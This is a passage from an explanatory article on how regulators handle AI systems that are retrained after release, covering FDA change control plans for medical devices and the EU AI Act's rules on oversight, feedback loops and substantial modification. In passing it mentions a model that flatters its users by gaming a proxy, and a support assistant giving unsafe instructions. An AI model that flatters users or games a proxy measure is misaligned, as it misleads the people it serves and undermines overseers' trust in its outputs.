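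Delay also does harm when the current version is dangerous. If the shop's assistant starts giving customers unsafe instructions, the shop should be able to stop it without waiting a week for approval. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night was this kind of quick repair. A sensible rule would let staff restore an approved version immediately but require more evidence before they release a new one.

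### Change plans for medical devices

When people can't review every update, they can decide beforehand which updates are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with *predetermined change control plans*, which developed from an approach it proposed in 2019. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and it issued a new version in August 2025.

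According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes a device's maker intends to make, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The maker can then use those methods to introduce the listed changes without a new application for each one.

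The protection therefore depends on the tests that the maker proposes and the FDA accepts. In the earlier hospital example, yearly retraining made doctors alternate between treating everybody and treating nobody. Even if a change plan allowed that retraining only when the new predictions matched the latest death rates to within two percentage points, a model retrained after a year of successful treatment would match the records perfectly and pass the test. Deaths would then double, although the maker had followed the plan.

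A better plan would require separate predictions for treated and untreated patients, or a trial that compares deaths with and without the model. It would also require comparing each update with several earlier versions to prevent bio-creep. The three-part structure allows all of this, but a plan could have all three parts and still use the wrong test.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include certain safety-related products, such as some medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Credit scoring for individuals is a listed purpose, so the bank's model would be high-risk. The shop's support assistant would not be. A general chatbot like ChatGPT is not high-risk either, unless someone adapts it for a high-risk purpose.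 Three of the Act's provisions directly concern retraining.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, detect unexpected behaviour, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The article doesn't require anyone to inspect an updated model before its release.

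Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. Makers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and they must take suitable measures against any such loops. The Council of the EU (2022) revised an early draft to clarify how feedback loops could produce biased output.

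This wording fits the patrol software, which sent officers back to a district it had already sent them to, but it fits other failures less well. The cancer centre's survival predictions were accurate after retraining, although they led doctors to withhold a treatment that worked. A model that flatters its users is gaming a proxy, but lawyers might not call that bias. Article 15(4) also doesn't specify a test that an updated model must pass.

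A bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity may not see that retraining is gradually shutting out one group. Article 4a, an amendment introduced by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets makers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to companies that use these systems and to other AI systems, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

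Article 43(4) of the AI Act comes closest to a rule on approving updates. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the maker determined in advance and included in the technical documentation don't count. CERRE, a think tank, received support or input for this work from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

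As with the FDA's plans, a company that describes a wide range of future changes at the start will need fewer new assessments, and CERRE calls this a strategic choice. But the FDA reviews its plans itself, while among the systems on the AI Act's list of purposes, only biometric ones can at present require an outside assessor, according to the 2026 regulation. The bank would therefore normally assess its own credit model.

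CERRE gives several examples in which the rule is hard to apply. In one, a retailer retrains a hiring model on the latest 12 months of job applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. It isn't clear when this becomes a substantial modification. The new data may also have the selective-labels problem.

In another example, a hospital uses AI systems from different makers. One predicts surgical risk, and another uses that prediction to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first system updates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those it was tested with, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The combination can become less safe even if each system complies with the rules.

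The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate procedure for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems. It is therefore unclear how the Act treats an A/B test in which a company shows an unreleased chatbot to a random group of users. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

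Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet. The 2026 regulation moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose, and set 2 August 2028 for those covered through product-safety law. The regulation didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article will have little practical effect before the same dates, because the requirements checked in an assessment don't apply until then.

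A system already on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, but the regulation refers to significant changes in design and doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a bank that introduced its credit model in November 2027 could retrain it every month on the loans it had approved without having to comply with Article 15(4).
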